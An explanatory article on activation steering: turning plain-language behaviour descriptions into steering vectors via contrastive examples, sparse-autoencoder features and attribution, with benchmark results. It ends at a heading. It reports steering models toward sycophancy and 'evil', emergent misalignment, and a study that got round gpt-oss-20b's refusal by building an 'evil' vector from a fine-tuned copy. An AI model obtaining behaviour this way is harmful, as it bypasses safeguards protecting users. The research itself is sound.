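# Turning plain-language descriptions of behavior into changes in a language model's activations

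## What it means to turn a description into an intervention

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights or the user's prompt. In early work, researchers chose the alteration by hand. A newer family of methods derives it from a plain-language description, such as "be less flattering".

### Activations and the basic edit

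A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long vector of numbers for each one. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes the parts of a layer as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

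Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. It depends only on the text up to and including that token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compares "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences because the words that show whether it means a pub or a rod come later.

An intervention is any change to activations during a run, and the basic one is an addition:

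h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a vector of the same length (the steering vector), and α is a number, the steering strength. If activations were only two numbers long, with h = (3, 1) and v = (0, 1), a strength of 4 would give h' = (3, 5). Later layers then process h' just as they would have processed h. Setting α to zero restores the original model, and a negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Most methods add the same αv at every token they modify. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out that many published techniques use exactly this formula at run time and differ only in how they obtain v.

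Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can change its behavior in a specific way instead of just adding noise. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store many concepts as directions in activation space, so moving along a direction turns a concept up or down. Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds, but it has held well enough for the edit to work on a fair number of behaviors.

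### From a pair of prompts to a pipeline

By 2016, people working on image generators were steering them by adding the difference between the average vectors of two sets of pictures. For language models, the usual starting point is *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), in which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described a method they called activation addition. They recorded GPT-2-XL's activations at one layer for the prompt "Love" and subtracted the activations for "Hate" at the same layer. Then they multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model completed "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without the vector, but with it the completion was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

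A second vector, computed by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings", made the model talk about weddings. When the vector was added at the most effective layer, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% normally. The effect was present at the first layer, grew until layer 6, and declined after that.

The method needs no training and only two short prompts, but a person did all the work of turning the description into an intervention. They chose "Love" and "Hate" as the pair, then tried different layers and coefficients until the output looked good.

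Later work replaced the pair with two sets of example texts, only one of which shows the behavior, and took the difference in means, which is the average activation on the set that shows the behavior minus the average on the other. By 2025 the examples were machine-generated. In the persona-vectors pipeline that Heyman and Vandeputte reuse, a user names a trait, and the pipeline generates instructions that encourage or discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge, which is a language model that scores outputs against a written rubric, then checks which answers show the trait, and a second judge checks that they are coherent.

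### What the sentence leaves open

An edit to a model's activations needs a direction, a layer and a strength, and a description such as "be less flattering" specifies none of them.

The most obvious thing missing from a plain-language description is the direction to use in the model's activations. "Less flattery" could mean fewer compliments, more disagreement, or a cooler tone, and each reading would need a different set of examples. The person or model that writes the examples chooses one of these readings, usually without noticing. The layer also matters, as the wedding experiment shows, but you couldn't tell from the wording of a request that layer 6 was the one to use.

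Strength is the easiest to underrate. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) show several answers from a model asked to explain natural selection while steered toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At a strength setting of 0.2, the model gives an ordinary explanation that opens with children in a playground. At 1.0, it describes a vibrant meadow at sunset before eventually reaching evolution. At 1.2, it writes about picnics and laughter and no longer mentions natural selection. The useful range can therefore be narrow. It also varies, because the effect of a given α depends on how long v is and how large the activations at that layer are. Wu and colleagues therefore scale most of their vectors to length 1 and state strength as a multiple of the largest value that the concept's direction reaches on sample text.

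The known methods differ mostly in how they find the direction v. One generates contrasting examples from the description and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. Another searches an existing dictionary of directions for one whose label fits. A third treats v as a set of adjustable numbers and trains it by gradient descent until the steered model is likely to produce sample outputs written for that behavior. To avoid training again for every request, a fourth method trains one network, once, to read any description and output the vector. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) did this with about 16,000 descriptions in *HYPERSTEER*. The last method puts the model's current state into words, edits the words, and converts the edited text back into activations. With all of these methods, the layer and strength mostly come from trial runs or convention.

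### Sparse autoencoders and their features

The ready-made dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a very large list. Each item is a feature. The network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that removes small values. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, σ is JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's value if it reaches that feature's own learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The result z has one entry per feature, which measures how active that feature is. The SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, about ten of which are active on a typical token. The decoder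 uses those few values to build ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the error between h and ĥ together with a penalty on the number of active features.

For steering, the useful part is W_dec. Its row for feature f, call it d_f, is a vector as long as an activation, so it can go straight into the basic edit as v. Another option is to clamp the feature, which means to fix its activity at some value α, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. A line of algebra shows how close the two are. Clamping changes only the f-th entry of z, from z_f to α, so the decoder's output moves by (α − z_f)d_f, and since the reconstruction error goes back in unchanged,

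h' = h + (α − z_f)d_f.

Clamping is therefore the same addition with a strength that varies by token, since it adds less to tokens where the feature is already active. In tests by Wu and colleagues, clamping did worse on average than plain addition, although it sounds like the better design.

An SAE learns its features without labels. Afterwards, a language model usually labels each feature by reading passages where the feature is active and writing a phrase to describe them. A search for "flattery" looks through these phrases, so its results can be no better than the labels.

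### How AxBench keeps score

Until 2025, most papers tested their own method on a few behaviors, which made the methods hard to compare. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to score these methods, prompting, and fine-tuning on the same scale.

The benchmark has 500 concepts for each model and layer, sampled from the labels of Gemma Scope features. They include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote when instructed to include the concept, and half are ordinary answers from the model under test. Each method builds its intervention from these examples or from the label alone. The steered model then responds to ten everyday instructions unrelated to the concept, at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the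 best strength for that concept, and the other five to compute the score.

GPT-4o-mini is also the judge. It rates every output 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept is present (C), whether the text relates to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F), with a short written explanation before each rating. The AxBench score of an output is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

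Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 would require dividing by zero, so the score is 0 by convention, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains. An ordinary average would give both outputs 1.33. The harmonic mean keeps a method from scoring well with fluent, relevant text that ignores the concept, or with many concept words that don't answer the prompt.

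Here are the mean scores of four methods, with the intervention at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2 and 9 billion parameters).

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting here means adding a paragraph of instructions, which a language model writes from the concept, before the user's request. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single direction both to detect the concept in text and to produce it.

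The figures are lower than they may look, because an output scores 0 if any of its three ratings is zero and otherwise scores 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.191 therefore means that at least 81% of outputs got a zero on at least one rating. Even with prompting, more than a quarter of the smaller model's outputs must have gotten one.

The last row surprised people, because the concepts were the SAE's own labels. Each feature was being asked to produce the very thing its label named. Wu and colleagues put at least part of the blame on the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen later gave that explanation some support. They relabeled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them against the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, tuned the strength for each feature separately, and on several forums got scores about level with LoRA, a light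 form of fine-tuning, though still short of prompting. (They kept only the fifty best matches per forum, a gentler test than 500 random concepts. When they drew features at random and used the original labels, they got roughly the old result.)

Scores also depend on the layer. On the 2B model, difference in means scores 0.297 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.633 at layer 10, both well above their layer-20 scores in the table.

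Later methods have scored higher than all four rows, including prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte reached 0.871 and 1.120 on the two models, and Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, reached 1.015 and 1.113 on descriptions that were not in their network's training data. Fine-tuning scores have also risen. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the 2B model, where Wu and colleagues had measured 0.641, so the 2025 scores partly reflect how well researchers had tuned each method at the time.

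A high AxBench score also shows less than the phrase "steering behavior" suggests. The benchmark's concepts are mostly narrow topics, and getting a model to mention rental equipment while answering an unrelated question is a different task from getting it to stop flattering people. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that the concepts are not organized by domain or level of detail. AxBench tests for side effects only on relevance and fluency, though broader tests have since begun to cover others.

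## Generating contrasting examples from the description

In the persona-vectors pipeline, introduced in a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, a language model generates the contrasting examples. Later papers reuse the pipeline with small changes.

### From a trait to a vector

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) ran the pipeline on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for eight personality dimensions, including empathy, formality and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They wanted to warn chatbot designers how their chatbots were likely to behave, but the steps are the same for making a steering vector.

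First, another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait. (A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message.) For empathy, one prompt asked for "compassion and genuine care", and its partner asked for detachment and told the model to dismiss the person's emotional state. Haiku also wrote 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost their job. These have to be questions where the trait can affect the answer, because a model asked for the boiling point of water will say much the same thing whether its instructions are warm or cold.

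Llama then answered every question under every prompt, giving 10 × 40 = 400 answers, and the researchers stored its activations. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers kept answers to positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to negative prompts that scored below 50, because models don't always follow the prompt, and a warm answer grouped with the cold ones would bring the two averages closer together. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) also required a coherence score of at least 50.

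The remaining step is to compute a difference in means. At each layer, Karny and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then averaged over the answers in each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's. Wu and Henriksson also computed versions from the prompt's tokens, using either all of them or only the last, but used the response average in their experiments. The response average is appealing because it measures the model's activations while it is behaving as the description asks.

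The calculation gives a separate vector for each layer, and the choice of which one to use can determine whether the method works. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a strength of 1. Adding the "careless" vector at layer 20 raised the model's carelessness score from 2.8 to 84.4, but adding it at layer 25 raised the score only to 17.5.

In their version, as in the original, the generator (the model that writes the prompts) also writes the judge's scoring rubric. They use half of the 40 questions to build the vector and the other half to test it. This fairly tests whether the vector works on new questions, but it can't detect a misreading of the description. If the generator takes "less flattering" to mean "fewer compliments", both the prompts and the rubric will favor fewer compliments, and the vector will pass.

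### What else the subtraction picks up

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the answers averaged (3, 1) under the empathetic prompts and (1, 0) under the detached ones. Then

v = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1).

Suppose also that the first coordinate tracks warmth and the second tracks the length of the answer. The empathetic answers happened to be longer as well as warmer, so their activations average higher on both coordinates. Adding v at a strength of 2 moves every activation by (4, 2), and the model becomes warmer and wordier. Changing the strength α can't add warmth without also adding length, because α scales both coordinates together.

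Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes most of the effect of topic, because both groups answer the same questions. Some of that effect can remain, because the judge may discard different questions from each group. Any systematic difference between the groups also remains, whether or not the description mentioned it.

Contrasting examples can differ in length as well as in the intended behavior. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), models told to be "engaging" gave the answer with more words in 74.6% of comparisons, compared with 20.9% for models told to be "efficient". *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, cautions that its own paired responses may differ in length and wording as well as in the strategy they are meant to isolate.

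One remedy is to match the examples. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. If matching brought both groups in the toy example to 0.5 on the second coordinate, the vector would be (3, 0.5) − (1, 0.5) = (2, 0), with no length effect. Other work controls much less. Venkatesh and Kurapath's *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a formality pair that contrasts a professional email summarizing quarterly performance with a text to a friend about the quarter, so the medium and audience change along with the formality.

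Matching only works for differences that somebody thought of, and it requires deciding which differences belong to the trait. For example, cutting the compliments from an answer also makes it shorter. One user may want brief, blunt answers, while another may want equally detailed answers without the praise, and generating more examples won't show which is intended.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an accidental difference in topic can harm a steering vector. For ten AxBench concepts, they built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single cluster of topics. They computed each vector as the concept's average activation minus the average across all the concepts. With the skewed set, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction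 was 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and its AxBench score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. When they used the topic labels to remove that direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, which showed that the topic had caused the drop.

The paper's method doesn't need topic labels. It measures how widely the activations for each concept spread around the common average, and keeps only the directions in which the target concept spreads more than the other concepts typically do. In the toy example, if the answers for every other trait also vary a lot in length, the method drops the second coordinate and leaves (2, 0). On the skewed data it scored 0.543. In the full AxBench comparison on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.84, against 0.48 for ordinary difference in means and 1.03 for prompting. The method needs labeled examples of other concepts, and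 it can only remove a nuisance that appears in them, so it would treat wordiness specific to the target trait as part of the trait.

Results from Wu and Henriksson suggest that a persona vector may encode more than the trait it is named for. They steered three models toward seven traits and their opposites while the models wrote short answers to school exam questions, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. On Qwen3-4B, steering toward any of the seven opposites lowered the grades, with "serious" and "factual" among the worst. If the vector for hallucination (making things up) encoded only that trait, subtracting it should have improved the answers or left them unchanged. The steering strength may also have contributed to the drop, since they used 2 for every trait, and Qwen3-32B showed no significant change at the same setting.

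### What to compare the trait with

The opposed prompt is itself a choice. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate it with film reviews. "This film is wonderful" can be set against "This film is awful", which is an opposite, or against "This film lasts two hours", which has no opinion in it. With μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ for the average activations on positive, negative and neutral examples, the two vectors are

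v_opposed = μ₊ − μ₋

v_neutral = μ₊ − μ₀.

Comparing empathetic answers with neutral ones can give a different direction from comparing them with detached ones, and neither comparison isolates warmth better in general. Suppose neutral answers in the toy example average (2, 1), so they are as long as the empathetic ones but less warm. The neutral comparison then gives (1, 0), which has no length component because the length difference came entirely from the detached answers being curt. If neutral answers averaged (2, 0) instead, the same comparison would give (1, 1), which has more length relative to warmth than the comparison with detached answers did.

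Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that opposing examples strengthened the evidence for both ends of a trait more consistently than neutral ones. This favors opposing prompts when a single intervention must work in both directions. But they tested conceptors, filters that rescale many directions of an activation at once, so the result may not carry over to adding a vector.

Some descriptions have no natural opposite. *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors for professional roles such as "environmentalist" to make a model's ideas more varied. It keeps five positive prompts per role but replaces the opposed ones with a standard neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then keeps only the role answers that the judge scores above 50 for the role and the neutral answers scored below 50.

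If the contrast is between a role prompt and a neutral one, the model acts a part in only one group of examples, so the subtraction may pick up role-playing in general. Opposed prompts mostly avoid this because the model acts a part in both groups. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected average activations for 275 roles in each of three models and found the main direction along which the roles differ. It ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, to characters such as ghost and bard. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim another identity, and at high strengths it often produced mystical, theatrical prose. A vector for "environmentalist minus helpful assistant" probably contains some of this direction.

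Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of all the role vectors before comparing them, which removes whatever the roles have in common. When matched opposites aren't available, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly recommends subtracting the whole dataset's average from the average over the examples that show the behavior.

### Which model writes the prompts

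A weaker generator might produce worse vectors, since its prompts determine what the description means. Feng and colleagues tested this by swapping the model that writes the prompts. They steered Llama-3-8B with the resulting vectors and scored it on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each of the Big Five traits, the standard dimensions of personality in psychology.

| Model that wrote the prompts | PersonalityBench score |
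|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Even the smallest generator beat activation addition (8.20), the earlier method built from a pair of prompts, and prompting with a single adjective (8.39). Fine-tuning scored 9.61. The gap is probably small because the generator only has to specify what to act out, and the target model supplies the behavior from its own knowledge.

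The Big Five are an easy case, however, because any language model's training data includes a great deal about what "outgoing" means. "Disagree when the user is wrong, but don't lecture" would be a harder test, because a small generator could ignore the second half. The scores also don't show whether the four generators led to similar vectors, since two vectors can raise the same trait but differ in what else they change.

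### Starting from a model's own mistakes

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) builds its two contrasting groups without a generator. It has the model answer multiple-choice questions from a dataset with known answers, then separates what the model got right from what it got wrong. In the paper's illustration, the model correctly says that a tiger's fur is orange but gives London as the capital of France. The paper compares three ways to use these groups.

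- The full-question version puts the tiger question, with all its answer options, in the positive group and the France question in the negative group.
- A second version does the same but keeps only the answer that the model chose, so the groups are "tiger, orange" and "France, London".
- The wrong-only version ignores the tiger. It sets "France, Paris" against "France, London".

In each case the vector is the difference in mean activations at the last token, and the software uses held-back questions to search for the best layer and strength. A run takes about 100 seconds. Across three open models, accuracy rose by 10.1% on ten tests of social bias, 5.2% on three of moral judgment, and 34.8% on two "alignment" tests, which measure truthfulness and sycophancy. Accuracy did not rise consistently on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, perhaps because a vector can change which answer a model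 gives without supplying information the model lacks.

Some of the largest alignment gains came with noticeably worse performance on other tasks. On the same two tests, the search chose strengths as high as 32 for sycophancy and 8 for truthfulness. When Cui and Chen ran the steered models on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, average accuracy fell by 21 percentage points with the sycophancy vector and 13 with the truthfulness vector. Capping the strength at 5 reduced the average drop to 9%. They recommend using a strength of about 1 and switching the vector off for other work.

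The wrong-only version did best on bias, but the full-question version did better on moral judgment. The second result is surprising, because the wrong-only version uses the same question in both groups, which cancels out the topic, whereas the full-question version uses entirely different questions in each.

A model's mistakes can also be concentrated in one type of question. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks at tasks where a model must say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model mostly fails on the contradictions, then "right minus wrong" is nearly the same as "follows minus contradicts", and the vector pushes the model toward one label regardless of the question. Something similar could happen with the bias tests. On many of their questions, the right answer is that there isn't enough information,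 and the typical error is to name a person anyway. A vector built from such errors might reduce prejudice, or it might just make the model say "can't tell" more often. The tests help to catch this by including questions that do have an answer. Cui and Chen also removed the answer options and had GPT-4o grade free-form replies, and the steered models still did better than the unsteered ones.

The method turns a dataset into a vector, so it only helps someone with a description if a dataset for that behavior already exists. If one does, its labels specify some details of the behavior that a one-sentence description does not.

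### An audit of 53 traits

Most tests of steering with persona vectors have covered only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) built vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits concern how a clinician talks to patients, 19 are general (including sycophancy, sarcasm and the Big Five), eight concern teaching young children, and nine concern working as an agent, such as being resourceful or ethical. Each trait has 40 questions. The paper steered at strengths from 0 to 2.5 across several layers and used gpt-oss-20b to score the answers from 0 to 100.

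They classify a trait by its baseline, which is the score without steering, and its gain, which is the rise in score from steering strength 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried. A trait is "natural" if the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10. It is "steerable" if the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with strength in at least one layer. It is "intractable" if the baseline is below 70 and steering barely changes the score, or if the pipeline can't produce a usable vector. The counts below are listed in the order steerable, natural, intractable.

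| Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general row for gpt-oss-20b adds up to 18 because the count leaves out "evil", for which the pipeline failed.

Steering worked best on exaggerated and undesirable styles. It raised hyperbole scores by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, and sycophancy scores by 33 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the traits it hardly changed were ones that training already encourages. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which clinician traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the models' defaults on 16 of the 17 traits. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where "dependable" scored 93.5 without steering and 92.7 at a steering strength of 2.

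This is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, however good its vector is. Zeng and colleagues found that the baseline and a check for refusals were enough to predict the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, so "natural" largely describes the unsteered model. The label also covers vectors that backfire. For example, gpt-oss-20b counts as naturally humorous, but adding its humor vector cut the humor score by 27 points. These scores are averages, which can hide individual inputs on which a vector has the opposite effect.

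The audit shows that a vector can make a model more sycophantic, but a request like "be less flattering" calls for the opposite, and the audit includes no systematic runs at negative strengths. Feng and colleagues did run some, and a strength of −1 lowered the score for "outgoing" from 45.4 to 23.2 and for "calm" from 96.1 to 54.8. This is decent evidence that subtracting a vector works for traits like these, including some that adding one can't raise any further.

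The pipeline can break when a model refuses to act out a trait. When prompted to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write answers, so there was no positive group to average. Zeng and colleagues got around this with a publicly available copy fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. They built the vector from the copy's answers and added it to the original model, whose average score for evil then peaked at 61.6. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44 points, and some still ended in refusal after the model's written reasoning described where the answer was heading. A refusal therefore blocks the usual way of finding a direction without removing the direction from the model. A trait can also resist steering for other reasons. Feng and colleagues obtained a vector for "self-interested", but at a strength of 2 it raised the score only from 7.7 to 20.8.

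The audit also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the general traits, at layer 20 and with both strengths at 2.5. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed at 50 or above and neither lost more than 20 points compared with steering for it alone. In 67 pairs, only one trait held up, and in the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points. Those 40 pairs, which include evil with sarcastic and angry with evil, were all among the 120 in which both traits were steerable. No pair with a natural trait failed in this way, which is not very surprising because the model shows those traits without steering.

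Oddly, the failed pairs had the most similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, against 0.13 for the pairs that combined well. One possible explanation is that the combined push was too strong. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c have a sum that is √(2 + 2c) times as long as either one, which is about 1.57 times for the failed pairs and 1.50 for the successful ones. That difference is small, but both sums are well above the push from either vector alone at the highest strength in the audit. Repeating the pairs at lower strengths, or adding random vectors of the same length, would help distinguish too strong a push from a real conflict between traits. Zeng and colleagues say they didn't run the random-vector control.

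## Choosing sparse features by label, activity or attribution

A vector made by subtracting average activations can carry length, topic or role-playing as well as the requested trait. An SAE can help avoid some of this because it splits an activation into thousands of separate directions, or features, so an intervention can use only the relevant ones. But someone still has to work out which of, say, 131,000 features correspond to "be less flattering".

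One way to choose features is to search the labels that language models have written for them. Another is to collect examples of the behavior and see which features are more active on them. A third is to estimate how much editing each feature would change the model's output. These methods often pick different features, because a feature can be active when a behavior occurs without causing it.

### Searching the labels

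Searching by label takes the least work because it needs no examples and no runs of the target model. But a label summarizes the passages where a feature is active, so it is not evidence of what happens when someone turns the feature up.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that is active on text in which the model says it is only an AI. They labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature at a strength of 1,000 (activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577) reduced the rate to zero. The rate should have stayed high if the label described the feature's effect. At a strength of 500, the model dropped the disclaimer and took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only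 a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Subtracting a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B produced a cleaner switch, to a collective "we".

Labels can also fail to show what features do together. The same researchers suppressed the disclaimer feature along with two others, labeled as philosophy of mind and wonder. Suppressing any one left the model's instructions for tomato soup or a flat tire intact, but suppressing all three filled the instructions with placeholder text. A strict check for placeholders flagged 7 of 72 outputs with all three suppressed, but only 6 of 2,400 when the activations were changed by the same amount in random directions, which suggests that the size of the change wasn't the cause. These results come from small models and a handful of features, so they show that labels can mislead but not how often.

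### Ranking by activity

Ranking by activity needs examples, which can come from the same kind of pipeline that produces persona vectors. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives a typical formula. For each feature f,

s_f = (average z_f on texts that show the behavior) − (average z_f on neutral texts),

where z_f is the feature's activity averaged over the tokens of a text. The method keeps the k features with the highest s_f and builds the steering direction from their rows of the decoder.

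This method again calculates the difference in means, but on feature activities, and keeps only the top k features. It doesn't automatically remove accidental differences. For example, if the flattering examples are also longer, a feature that tracks length can still rank near the top, but a person can see it in the list and delete it.

Activity ranking often works reasonably well. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared it with a difference-in-means vector on three tasks. For making Llama-2-7B less toxic, the success rate was 62.8% without steering, 67.9% with the difference-in-means vector and 80.8% with features ranked by activity. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 70.8% with the vector and 73.8% with the ranked features. The vector did slightly better on another Gemma-2-2B task, which tests how the model handles conflicting knowledge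 (60.3% against 58.5%).

But the lists can include features whose labels seem unrelated to the behavior. Two of the top five features for reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B have obviously relevant labels, about anger and vulgar sexual language. The other three are labeled as creativity in the arts, differing values in relationships, and medical test results.

It is sensible to treat the ranking as a shortlist and test each feature by steering with it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* does this with the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several related to helpful-assistant personas, and the steering tests linked them causally to aligned behavior. This approach still misses any important feature that the ranking leaves off the shortlist.

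### Estimating the effect on the output

Attribution estimates how much a stated edit would change a stated output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define it as

attribution = average over prompts of Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H).

H is the model's activation on a prompt, and F(H) is a single number computed from the output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The edit, Δ(H), is the vector that the intervention adds to H. The gradient, ∇F(H), contains the rate at which F changes as each coordinate of H increases. The dot product of the edit and the gradient is the change in F that the edit would cause if F's slope stayed constant along it.

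Suppose a toy activation has two coordinates, with one feature pointing along each, and F is the log-probability of a flattering answer. The intervention is ablation, which sets a feature's activity to zero.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on flattering examples | 8 | 3 |
| Activity on neutral examples | 2 | 1 |
| Difference in activity | 6 | 2 |
| Gradient of F along the feature | 0.01 | 0.5 |
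| Attribution of ablating it | −0.08 | −1.5 |

Ablating A on the flattering examples is the edit (−8, 0), whose product with the gradient (0.01, 0.5) is −0.08. Ablating B is the edit (0, −3), which gives −1.5. A ranks first by activity, but removing it would leave the flattering answer with about 92% of its original probability, compared with about 22% for removing B. A feature like A might respond to something that often accompanies flattery, such as a user's exclamation marks, but that later layers hardly use when choosing the next word.

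Attribution has to multiply the change in a feature's activity by the gradient on each prompt before averaging across prompts. For example, suppose a feature has activity 4 and gradient 0.5 on one prompt, and activity 0 and gradient −0.5 on another. The average gradient is zero, so multiplying the averages would give an attribution of zero. But ablation changes the activity only on the first prompt, so the products are −2 and 0, and the attribution is their average, −1. For the features that Guo and colleagues examined, the part of the attribution that separate averages miss was larger than the part they capture in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

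Which features to choose also depends on the kind of edit. Ablation removes a feature's existing activity, so a feature that is inactive on the prompts has zero attribution. Steering adds a fixed amount, so an inactive feature can have a large attribution if the gradient along it is large. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain that the gradient alone finds features that could produce an output, while weighting it by activity finds features that did produce it. In an experiment on image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) found that selecting features by gradient alone gave a larger response at low strengths but leveled off sooner. It also became less selective than activity-weighted selection when the edit included more features.

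Attribution takes little compute. One backward pass per prompt produces the gradient, and each feature's attribution is then a multiplication. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used an SAE with about two million features, and a separate test run for each would have taken too much compute.

### From an answer to a behavior

Attribution requires F to be a number, which a word like "flattery" doesn't provide. Dupre la Tour and Mossing addressed this by comparing pairs of completions to the same prompt. One of their models sometimes inappropriately validated a simulated user's beliefs, which is close to the behavior that "be less flattering" is meant to reduce. They collected 148 pairs, each with an undesirable completion and an appropriate one, and computed every feature's attribution for both. The difference estimates how much more a feature contributes to the undesirable completion than to the appropriate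 one.

They then steered with each of the top 100 features and graded the new outputs. More of these features changed the behavior than did the top 100 ranked by activity, and the average change was larger. They found the same in a model that had become more broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The comparison is imperfect because the activity ranking compared the misbehaving model with a separate aligned model, while attribution used pairs from the misbehaving model alone.

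The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It was also the strongest for steering a separate, well-behaved model toward each problem, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The passages that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces provocative, extreme prose, so a label search for "flattery" would almost certainly have missed it.

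*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) instead trains a simple classifier on the model's last layer to recognize a concept and uses the classifier's score as F. Features chosen by attribution generally moved that score much more than features whose activity correlated with the concept, partly because attribution selects features for their effect on that score.

### What activity data can't settle

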